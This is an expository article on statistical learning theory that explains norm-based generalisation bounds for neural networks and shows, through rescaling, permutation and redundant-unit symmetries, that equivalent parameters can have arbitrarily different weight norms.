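# Why weight norms do not measure the capacity of a neural network: equivalent parameters and generalisation bounds

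## How generalisation bounds came to depend on the size of the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Generalisation is the network's performance on other examples. In statistical learning theory, generalisation bounds are theorems that limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Since the 1990s, many of these bounds have included a norm of the weights, a single number that measures their overall size, and a larger norm gives a weaker guarantee. However, many different weight settings, some with very large norms, can produce the same input-output function. It is therefore unclear how the norm relates to the function, even though the bounds seem to imply that small weights make a network simple.

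### Networks, losses and the generalisation gap

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, and every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each coordinate. The activation here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. A network with $L$ layers computes

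$$f_w(x)=W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)).$$

The coordinates between layers are the outputs of hidden units, and each row of a matrix holds the incoming weights of one unit. A bias, a constant that a unit adds to its input, can be treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The entries of all the matrices form one long parameter vector $w$. For a fixed architecture (the number of layers and the number of units in each), every $w$ yields a function $f_w$. Training changes $w$, but the predictions depend on $w$ only through $f_w$.

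A loss function scores each prediction against the correct answer. In what follows, the score is 0 for a good prediction and at most 1 for a bad one. The training loss $\hat{\mathcal E}(f)$ is the average over the $n$ training examples. The expected loss $\mathcal E(f)$ is the average over the distribution those examples came from, and nobody can compute it directly. The generalisation gap is $\mathcal E(f)-\hat{\mathcal E}(f)$. A classifier that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 10% of all images has a gap of eight percentage points.

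For a function chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is almost certainly small, by the law of large numbers. This argument fails for a trained network, because training uses the data to choose the function and may choose one that fits by luck. The standard remedy is to bound the gap for every candidate function at once. The lecture notes *Generalization* (2024) begin with a finite list of $N$ candidates, where with probability at least $1-\delta$ every gap is at most $\sqrt{(\ln N+\ln(2/\delta))/2n}$. If we choose the best of 100 untrained networks on 10,000 examples, for instance, the gap is at most about two percentage points, at 95% confidence. A real architecture contains infinitely many functions, so $\ln N$ has to be replaced by some other measure of the richness of the class, which is called its capacity.

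### Rademacher complexity and the linear case

The measure that most norm-based bounds use is Rademacher complexity. Take the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, throw away their labels, and flip a fair coin for each to get signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$. (These signs have nothing to do with the activation $\sigma$; the clash of notation is traditional.) The complexity of a class $\mathcal F$ on these inputs is

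$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i),$$

the average, over coin flips, of the best match that any function in the class achieves with pure noise. A class with one function scores 0. A class whose outputs can realise every pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ on the sample scores 1, the worst possible value for outputs of that size.

Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, derives the link to the gap by a trick called symmetrisation. The first step replaces the expected loss by the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of $n$ examples. Since both samples come from the same distribution, swapping an example in one with its counterpart in the other changes nothing on average, and a swap amounts to flipping a sign. Splitting the resulting expression into its two halves gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity. With a concentration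 inequality on top, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathcal E(f)-\hat{\mathcal E}(f)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Rad}(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ is the class of losses that functions in $\mathcal F$ incur and the expectation runs over training samples. A further lemma removes the loss: if the loss changes by at most $M$ times any change in the prediction (it is $M$-Lipschitz), then the complexity of the losses is at most $M$ times that of the predictions.

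So everything turns on computing $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)$, and for linear predictors this takes a few lines. Let $\mathcal F$ contain the functions $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\lVert w\rVert\le B$, and let every input have $\lVert x_i\rVert\le R$, both in the ordinary Euclidean norm. For given signs, the sum in the definition is $w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$. The best $w$ points in the direction of the vector $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ and has length $B$, so the supremum is $B\lVert\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\rVert$. The average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length. On expanding the square, the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$ average to zero because the signs are independent, which leaves $\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2\le nR^2$. Dividing by $n$,

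$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\ \le\ \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates of $w$, so a linear predictor with a million weights has the same guarantee as one with ten if their norms are equal. Doubling the permitted norm quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls it "tempting" to think that low-norm functions are easy to learn and high-norm functions are hard. This idea is at least well defined for linear predictors, because a linear function on the whole input space determines its weights. If $w\cdot x=v\cdot x$ for every $x$, then setting $x$ to each coordinate unit vector in turn shows that $w=v$. The norm $\lVert w\rVert$ is therefore a property of the function, namely the steepest rate at which the prediction can change as the input moves. Whether the norm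 is also a property of the function for deeper networks still needs checking.

### From counting weights to measuring them

Before theorists used weight norms in generalisation bounds, they used the number of weights. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) gave sample sizes for networks of threshold units in terms of the number of nodes and weights. The number of examples required grew at least as fast as the number of weights. In practice, networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights, and the bounds gave no useful guarantee in those cases.

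Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …*, proposed an explanation, and published the full version as *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). The result concerns networks of sigmoid units, whose activation is smooth and bounded, in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most $A$. The probability of misclassifying a new example is at most the proportion of training examples that the network fails to get "distinctly correct", meaning on the right side of zero by a set amount, plus a term of order

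$$(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the input dimension and $c$ a constant. The number of hidden units is free. The theorem also lent support to two habits of practitioners, weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights during training) and early stopping, both of which keep weights small.

The case against counting parameters has since become stronger. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out that common architectures can fit random labels, so a measure with one value for the whole architecture cannot distinguish a network that learned something from one that memorised noise. In the terms above, a class that can match any pattern of signs has the maximum Rademacher complexity, which makes the bound on the gap useless. Neyshabur and colleagues also note that widening a network,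 which adds parameters, can lower its error on new data even when its training error does not change. A theory of generalisation therefore has to distinguish between functions within one architecture. The size of the weights was the obvious candidate for doing this, since it had already worked for linear predictors.

The linear argument carries over only partly to neural networks. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, consider a single weight matrix followed by an arbitrary fixed Lipschitz function. A linear predictor with one output needs on the order of $B^2/\epsilon^2$ examples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$. With a matrix whose entries have Euclidean norm at most $B$, the number can be exponential in $B^2/\epsilon^2$, though it still does not depend on the number of weights. Better results need more structure,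 which ReLU networks have because their activation acts on each coordinate separately and satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for every $c>0$.

### Group norms and products of norms

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, worked out which norms suffice for ReLU networks of any width. Their family of norms has two indices. For a matrix $W_k$, first take the $p$-norm of the incoming weights of each unit, then take the $q$-norm of the resulting list over units, and write $\lVert W_k\rVert_{p,q}$ for the result. Setting $p=q=2$ gives the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Setting $q=\infty$ picks out the unit with the largest incoming weights. The layers then combine in either of two ways:

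$$\mu_{p,q}(w)=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^L\lVert W_k\rVert_{p,q}^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \gamma_{p,q}(w)=\prod_{k=1}^L\lVert W_k\rVert_{p,q}.$$

The overall group norm $\mu$ sums over the layers, whereas $\gamma$ takes a product over them. With $p=q=2$, $\mu$ is the quantity that weight decay penalises. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives $\gamma_{p,q}\le(\mu_{p,q}/L^{1/q})^L$, so a limit on $\mu$ implies a limit on $\gamma$.

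Their Theorem 1 concerns the functions that networks of width $H$ with one output and $\gamma_{p,q}(w)\le\gamma$ can compute. For finite $p$, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most

$$\gamma\,\Big(2H^{[1/p^*-1/q]_+}\Big)^{L-1}\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\mathrm{lin}}.$$

Here $1/p+1/p^*=1$, the notation $[a]_+$ means $\max(a,0)$, and $\mathrm{Rad}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the complexity of linear predictors whose weight vector has $p$-norm at most 1. Substituting $(\mu/L^{1/q})^L$ for $\gamma$ gives the bound in terms of the overall norm $\mu$.

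With $p=q=2$, the exponent of $H$ is zero and the bound becomes $2^{L-1}R\,\prod_k\lVert W_k\rVert_F/\sqrt n$. For a single layer this is $BR/\sqrt n$ again. The proof removes one layer at a time, each time multiplying the bound by that layer's norm and a factor of at most 2, until only the linear bound on the inputs is left.

The bound does not depend on width whenever $1/p+1/q\ge1$. This condition is nearly sharp. Neyshabur and colleagues show that when it fails, networks with three or more layers and enough hidden units can realise every labelling of arbitrarily many points with arbitrarily small $\gamma$, so limiting the norm does not by itself guarantee generalisation. The condition fails, for example, when the limit is on the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights ($p=2$, $q=\infty$).

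Depth is a worse problem. Ten layers with a Frobenius norm of 2 each give $2^9\cdot2^{10}$, about half a million. With 50,000 examples and inputs of norm 1, the bound on the complexity is then above 2,000, although the gap between training and test error cannot exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. The factor $2^{L-1}$ is an artefact of the proof, and later work replaced it with $\sqrt L$, but the product of norms remained. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) notes that even if no layer can stretch a vector, the required number of examples is still $r^L$ for matrices of rank $r$ with equal nonzero singular values. The 2015 paper also contains a lower bound, which shows that limiting $\mu$ alone cannot avoid exponential growth with depth.

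### The spectral bound and the margin

A Frobenius norm adds up a matrix's action in all directions, but what an input undergoes on its way through the network depends on how much each matrix can stretch a vector. That maximum stretch is the spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_\sigma$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built their bound around it. For ReLU networks their spectral complexity is

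$$C(w)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\lVert W_i\rVert_\sigma\Big)\Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\lVert W_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert W_i\rVert_\sigma^{2/3}}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

The product in front is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The second bracket is a correction whose numerators sum, over the units of a layer, the Euclidean norm of the difference between the unit's incoming weights and those in a reference matrix $M_i$, which the user fixes before seeing the data. Zero is the simplest choice, but the identity matrix suits some architectures better. With $M_i=0$, each ratio $\lVert W_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}/\lVert W_i\rVert_\sigma$ lies between 1 and the number of units in the layer, and is near 1 when a single unit carries almost all the weight. The correction is then at least $L^{3/2}$, so it still depends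 on depth, although neither depth nor width appears explicitly in $C(w)$.

The two brackets come from the two halves of the proof. The proof approximates the infinite class of networks by a finite collection, called a cover, so that every network in the class has outputs on the training data close to those of some member of the cover. The size of the matrices determines how many members the cover needs at each layer, which gives the correction. Each later layer can multiply an approximation error by at most its spectral norm, which gives the product.

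The remaining ingredient is the margin. For an example with correct class $y$, the margin is the score of $y$ minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and large when it does so with room to spare. Fix a threshold $\theta>0$. The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chance of misclassifying a new example is at most

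$$\hat p_\theta+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert_2\,C(w)}{\theta\,n}\ln H+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat p_\theta$ is the proportion of training examples with margin at most $\theta$, $H$ is now the largest dimension of any layer, including input and output, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The factor $\lVert X\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared input norms. It is at most $R\sqrt n$, so the main term is again of the form norm times $R/\sqrt n$, as in the linear case, with $C(w)/\theta$ in the place of $B$.

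Dividing $C(w)$ by the margin threshold $\theta$ accounts for the scale of the scores. If we multiply the last weight matrix by 10, all scores grow tenfold, but the ranking of the classes stays the same, and so does every decision of the classifier. If $M_L=0$, $C(w)$ also grows tenfold, because the last spectral norm does and the ratios in the correction stay the same. The margins grow tenfold too, so raising the threshold to $10\theta$ leaves the same training examples below it and keeps the ratio of $C(w)$ to the threshold unchanged.

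The norm of a classifier's weights means very little unless it is divided by the margin. Neyshabur and colleagues observed in 2017 that shrinking all the weights can make the norm arbitrarily small without changing the number of errors. During training, however, the weights keep growing after the network fits its data, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero only as the scores go to infinity. Their final norm therefore depends mostly on when training stops. The margin is no more useful without the norm. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a hypothetical bound with the margin in the denominator and no norm in the numerator, and rejects it because scaling up the weights would make the margin arbitrarily large.

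Bartlett and colleagues also found, when training the image classifier AlexNet on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, that the product of spectral norms kept rising after the generalisation gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed the rise. The raw margins were similar for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for the random labels. This is decent evidence that the ratio tracks something about the difficulty of the task, though it comes from essentially one architecture. Ledent and colleagues describe bounds of this generation as largely vacuous, meaning that their numerical values are too large to guarantee anything useful.

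### A bound from 2025

Work on norm-based bounds has continued regardless. Because trained deep networks tend to have weight matrices of approximately low rank, Ledent and colleagues measure each matrix by a Schatten quasi-norm. If $s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the singular values of $W$ (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions), then $\lVert W\rVert_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p=\sum_j s_j^p$. At $p=2$ this is the squared Frobenius norm. As $p$ falls towards 0, every nonzero term tends to 1, so the sum tends to the rank.

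For ReLU networks with zero reference matrices and the margin loss at threshold $\theta$ (1 for an error, falling to 0 as the margin rises to $\theta$), their Theorem 3.2 bounds the generalisation gap by

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{n}}+\Big(\frac L\theta\Big)^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}\;Q\right),$$

$$Q^2=\sum_{\ell=1}^L\Big(R\prod_{i=1}^L\lVert W_i\rVert_\sigma\Big)^{\frac{2p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}}\left(\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert_{\mathrm{sc},p_\ell}^{p_\ell}}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert_\sigma^{p_\ell}}\right)^{\frac{2}{p_\ell+2}}(h_\ell+h_{\ell-1})^{1+\frac{p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}}.$$

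Here $h_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$, and $p$ is the largest of the indices $p_\ell$. The bound holds for all choices of $p_\ell$ between 0 and 2 at once, so the user can tune them after training. When every $p_\ell=0$, the product of spectral norms disappears and $Q^2$ is the sum of $(h_\ell+h_{\ell-1})\,\mathrm{rank}(W_\ell)$, which amounts to counting the parameters of low-rank matrices. For layers of equal width $H$ and rank $r$, the main term then requires about $HrL^2$ examples, compared with $H^2L^2$ for a plain parameter count. Larger indices move the bound from counting parameters towards measuring norms, so that small singular values lower it even when they are not exactly zero. The bound still depends somewhat on width even at $p_\ell=2$. A later paper, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*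 (2026), again bounds a Rademacher complexity over weight matrices of limited Frobenius norm.

### From a class of networks to one trained network

The Rademacher bound applies to a class fixed before seeing the data, such as all predictors with norm at most $B$. Ordinary training does not limit the norm of the weights. Setting $B$ to the norm of the trained weights would make the class depend on the data, so the bound would not directly apply.

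The repair is to prove the bound for many classes at once. In the linear case, take the classes $\lVert w\rVert\le1$, $\lVert w\rVert\le2$, $\lVert w\rVert\le3$ and so on, and allow the $k$-th bound to fail with probability $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the bounds hold together. After training, round the norm of $w$ up to the next whole number $k$ and use the $k$-th bound. For a 1-Lipschitz loss it reads

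$$\mathcal E(f_w)-\hat{\mathcal E}(f_w)\ \le\ \frac{2kR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(k(k+1))}{2n}}.$$

The bound includes an extra logarithm because the norm is not known in advance. With 50,000 examples, $\delta=0.01$ and a norm of 1,000, this logarithm raises the second term from about 0.007 to 0.014. The first term, which grows with the norm itself, is much larger, at about 8.9 for inputs of norm 1.

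Bartlett and colleagues do the same with a finer grid that has separate levels for the margin, the size of the data and both norms of every layer. Bartlett had already noted in 1996 that the technique works for a limit on the weights. In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues described the general recipe, which is to choose a complexity measure, compute its value for the learned network, and apply the capacity bound for all networks whose complexity is at most that value.

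The step is sound, but when people apply the bound to a trained network, they replace $B$, which described a class of functions in the original theorem, with the norm of the particular weights that training returned. In a deep network, many other weight settings compute the same function.

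## When different weights compute the same function

Two parameter vectors $w$ and $w'$ for the same architecture are equivalent if $f_w(x)=f_{w'}(x)$ for every input $x$. Equivalent parameters make the same predictions, so they have the same training loss, expected loss and generalisation gap. For linear predictors, no two different parameter vectors are equivalent, but in a ReLU network with at least one hidden unit, every parameter vector has infinitely many equivalents.

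The condition has to hold for every input, not only the training data. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show how much more freedom the weights have if the outputs must match on only $k$ fixed inputs. In a network with one hidden layer of more than $k$ units, we can change the weights of all but $k$ units freely, then solve a linear system for the outgoing weights of the other $k$ so that the $k$ outputs stay the same. This works whenever the $k\times k$ matrix of those units' activations is invertible. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured a similar freedom in ReLU networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. In the second and third hidden layers of well-fitted networks, between 16% and 64% of the directions in a layer's parameter space left the outputs on 10,000 training images unchanged to first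 order. Moving along such directions keeps the fit to those images, but the resulting parameters are not equivalent, because the predictions on new images may change, and with them the generalisation gap.

### Rescaling a unit

The ReLU satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for every $c>0$, a property called positive homogeneity. The leaky ReLU, $\max(z,\alpha z)$ with a small positive slope $\alpha<1$, also has it. The equation can fail for negative $c$, since $\sigma(-1)=0$ while $-\sigma(1)=-1$. Tanh is not positively homogeneous, because for any $z>0$, $c\tanh(z)$ exceeds 1 when $c$ is large enough, while $\tanh(cz)$ never does.

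Consider a hidden unit with incoming weights $a$, bias $b$ and a vector $v$ of outgoing weights. When the unit receives $x$, it contributes $v\,\sigma(a\cdot x+b)$ to the next layer. Now multiply $a$ and $b$ by some $c>0$ and divide $v$ by $c$. The contribution becomes

$$\frac vc\,\sigma(c\,a\cdot x+c\,b)=\frac vc\,c\,\sigma(a\cdot x+b)=v\,\sigma(a\cdot x+b).$$

The next layer receives the same input as before, so the network's output does not change. This holds for a unit at any depth, because $x$ can be the network's input or the output of an earlier layer. This change of the weights is called a neuron-wise rescaling.

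The bias has to be scaled by the same factor as the incoming weights, or the unit would switch on at a different place. The unit $\sigma(x-1)$ is active for $x>1$. Multiplying only the weight by 10 gives $\sigma(10x-1)$, which is active for $x>0.1$. Multiplying the bias by 10 as well gives $\sigma(10x-10)$, which is again active for $x>1$.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output will serve as the running example. It computes

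$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2),$$

and for every $c>0$ the following weights, with all biases zero, produce this function:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}c&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1/c&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Substituting the weights gives $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)=\tfrac1c\,\mathrm{relu}(cx_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)=f(x)$. With $c=1000$ and the input $(3,-2)$, the hidden units output 3000 and 0, and the network outputs $3000/1000+0=3$. With $c=1$, the hidden units output 3 and 0, and the network again outputs 3. The largest weight can be arbitrarily large because $c$ has no upper limit.

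### Whole layers, channels and shortcuts

Rescaling every unit of a deep network at once is easiest to write with matrices. Let $h_l$ be the vector of outputs of layer $l$, and let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix that holds one positive factor for each unit of that layer. Set $D_0=D_L=I$, because the inputs and outputs of the network must keep their scale. The new parameters are

$$W_l'=D_lW_lD_{l-1}^{-1},\qquad b_l'=D_lb_l.$$

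Suppose the previous layer outputs $D_{l-1}h_{l-1}$ instead of $h_{l-1}$. Then layer $l$ computes $W_l'D_{l-1}h_{l-1}+b_l'=D_l(W_lh_{l-1}+b_l)$, and by positive homogeneity the activation turns this into $D_lh_l$. By induction, the output of every layer $l$ is multiplied by $D_l$, and since $D_L=I$ the final output does not change. We can choose one factor freely for each hidden unit.

In a layer-wise rescaling, all units in a layer share one factor, so $D_l=d_lI$. Each matrix $W_l$ is then multiplied by $c_l=d_l/d_{l-1}$, and the product $c_1c_2\cdots c_L$ equals 1. Each bias vector $b_l$ is multiplied by $d_l=c_1c_2\cdots c_l$. Multiplying $b_l$ by $c_l$ alone would in general change the function.

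The same rescaling works in more realistic architectures, with some restrictions. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) covers convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and each filter produces one channel, a grid of outputs. Because the positions share their weights, a channel can only be rescaled as a whole. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 hidden values but only 64 free scaling factors. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, is positively homogeneous, so it does not interfere with the rescaling.

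A residual block adds its input to its output, for instance as

$$h\ \mapsto\ h+\sigma\big(K_2\,\sigma(K_1h+b_1)+b_2\big).$$

The channels between $K_1$ and $K_2$ can be rescaled freely, but the output channels cannot be rescaled independently of $h$, because the shortcut passes $h$ on without multiplying it by any weight. If a channel of $h$ grows tenfold, the same channel must grow tenfold in the output of this block and of every later block on the same shortcut. All residual blocks in a stack therefore share one scaling factor per channel, which the layers before the stack must apply and the layers after it must undo.

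Deng and colleagues also checked numerically how much of the local redundancy comes from rescaling. One of their residual networks had 637 parameters and 12 channels with a free scaling factor. They first adjusted the biases so that every channel switched on for some inputs and off for others, then computed the derivatives of the outputs on 5,096 inputs with respect to all the parameters. The matrix of derivatives had rank 625, which is 637 minus 12. So the rescaling directions were the only ones in which this network's outputs did not change to first order.

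### Other symmetries

A transformation that takes every parameter vector to an equivalent one is a symmetry of the architecture. Rescaling is one family among several, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the others. Most of them have one explanation. If a matrix $G$ can pass through the activation, in the sense that $\sigma(Gz)=\rho(G)\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$ and some invertible matrix $\rho(G)$, then the network can apply $G$ before the activation and undo it afterwards:

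$$W_2\,\rho(G)^{-1}\,\sigma(GW_1x+Gb_1)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1).$$

The allowed matrices therefore depend on the activation. For ReLU, they are the positive diagonal matrices, the permutation matrices and the products of the two.

**Permutation.** Reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged if they all use the same activation. For a permutation matrix $P$, the reordering is $(W_1,b_1,W_2)\mapsto(PW_1,Pb_1,W_2P^\top)$. A layer of 128 units has $128!\approx3.86\times10^{215}$ orderings. Permutations change the positions of the weights but not their sizes.

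Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. For a whole layer, this maps $(W_1,b_1,W_2)$ to $(SW_1,Sb_1,W_2S)$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\pm1$. A layer of $h$ units has $2^h$ choices of $S$.

**Linear layers.** With no activation between two layers, replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix $G$, because $W_2W_1=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)$. $G$ can be a rotation or a shear as well as a rescaling.

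**Attention.** Transformers, the architecture of current language models, contain such linear pairs. In attention, each position in a sequence assigns scores to the others and uses them to average information from those positions. If the rows of $X$ represent the positions, the scores come from $XW_QW_K^\top X^\top$, where $W_Q$ is the query matrix and $W_K$ the key matrix. The scores depend on these matrices only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$, so replacing $(W_Q,W_K)$ with $(W_QG^{-1},W_KG^\top)$ for an invertible matrix $G$ does not change them. Similarly, the value matrix $W_V$, which selects the information to average, and the output matrix $W_O$, which maps the average to the output, can be replaced with $(W_VG^{-1},GW_O)$, where $G$ can be a different invertible matrix. For an attention head of dimension 128, each $G$ has 16,384 free entries. Many language models also rotate queries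 and keys by angles that depend on the position, which restricts the $G$ for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to matrices that commute with the rotations.

**Normalisation.** Batch normalisation subtracts from each unit's input its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Any positive factor in the preceding weights cancels, $\mathrm{BN}(DWX)=\mathrm{BN}(WX)$ for every positive diagonal $D$. In contrast to the other cases, no later weight has to compensate. We can multiply the weights by a million and change nothing else. (Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, which makes the invariance slightly inexact.)

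### Redundant units

All of these symmetries apply for any weights. Some parameter vectors have further equivalents because their weights take particular values, and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer we can identify these vectors geometrically.

Each unit creates a crease in the function along the hyperplane $a\cdot x+b=0$, where the unit switches on. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, calculate that the slope perpendicular to the hyperplane jumps by $v\lVert a\rVert$, which is the strength of the crease. Rescaling changes neither the hyperplane nor this product. In the running example, the creases lie along $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$, and both have strength 1, the first because $\tfrac1c\cdot c=1$. If several units have the same hyperplane, the strength of the crease is the sum $\sum_iv_i\lVert a_i\rVert$, and the function does not determine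 how much each unit contributes.

If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, and outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, they contribute $(v_1+v_2)\,\sigma(a\cdot x+b)$, which depends on the outgoing weights only through their sum. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses this to build networks with different weights that compute the same function, by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. It also inserts units with zero outgoing weights, whose incoming weights can be anything. Both constructions also work with activations other than ReLU.

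Nothing prevents the two outgoing weights from having opposite signs. If they are $M$ and $-M$, the copies cancel exactly, for every value of $M$. With two extra hidden units, the running example can be written as

$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)+M\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)-M\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2).$$

The parameters with $M=1$ and with $M=1{,}000{,}000$ are equivalent, but no sequence of rescalings and permutations turns one into the other. A rescaling preserves the product $\lVert a\rVert\,|v|$ for each unit, and a permutation only reorders these products. Here the product is $\sqrt2\,M$ for both copies, so it differs between the two parameters.

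A ReLU unit can also be dead, meaning that it outputs zero for every input, and its outgoing weights can then take any values without changing the function. In the first layer, a unit with nonzero incoming weights always activates somewhere if the inputs range over the whole space. But if the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, a sufficiently negative bias keeps its output at zero. Dead units arise more easily in deeper layers, because the outputs of the previous ReLU layer are never negative. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(-h_1-h_2-1)$ is zero for all $h_1,h_2\ge0$. Leaky ReLU units cannot die in this way, since their slope is never zero.

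There is one more kind of equivalence in the shallow case. It comes from the identity $\mathrm{relu}(z)-\mathrm{relu}(-z)=z$. Turning a unit around, so that it is active on the other side of its hyperplane, leaves the crease where it was and changes the function only by a linear term. If several units turn around together, the linear terms can cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this example:

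$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{relu}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{relu}(-x_2-1)-6\\&\quad=\mathrm{relu}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2+1)-10.\end{aligned}$$

At the origin both sides equal $-6$. For every input, the difference between the two sums of ReLUs is $(x_1+x_2-2)+(-x_1-1)+(-x_2-1)=-4$, and the constants offset this difference. The networks have no dead, duplicated or cancelling units, and their three hyperplanes are all different.

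With more layers, even the layer in which a crease arises can be ambiguous. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses the identity $1-\mathrm{relu}(t)=\min(1,1-t)$ to construct equivalent networks of different depths, which no symmetry of a single layer can connect. Similar pairs exist within one architecture. The functions

$$\mathrm{relu}\big(1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1)\big)$$

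both clip $x$ to the interval from 0 to 1, and both fit into a network with two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. On the left, the crease at $x=0$ comes from the second layer, and on the right it comes from the first.

### When the function determines the weights

These examples raise the question of how far a network's function determines its weights. A parameter vector is identifiable if the architecture's standard symmetries can turn it into any equivalent vector. These symmetries are permutations and sign flips for tanh, and permutations and rescalings for ReLU.

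In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that a tanh network with one hidden layer is identifiable if it is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Such a network is minimal exactly when no unit has only zero outgoing weights, no unit has only zero incoming weights (its output would be constant), and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a common sign. A minimal tanh network with one hidden layer of $h$ units therefore has exactly $2^h\,h!$ equivalent parameter vectors, counting itself. For $h=2$ there are eight, and their weights have the same absolute values, so the unlimited growth in the running example requires a redundant unit or a different activation. Shortly after Sussmann's proof, Charles Fefferman extended the result to deeper networks whose parameters avoid coincidences such as zero weights, biases of equal absolute value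 within a layer, and certain simple fractions among the ratios of weights. He showed that the function of such a network also determines its number of layers and units.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan classifies all the equivalences and finds only the kinds described above, together with constant units, which can be absorbed into the output bias. With a single output, the following conditions make a network identifiable:

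- every outgoing weight $v_i$ is nonzero;
- no two of the vectors $(a_i,b_i)$ are multiples of each other;
- no sum of some of the vectors $v_ia_i$, each with a plus or minus sign, is zero.

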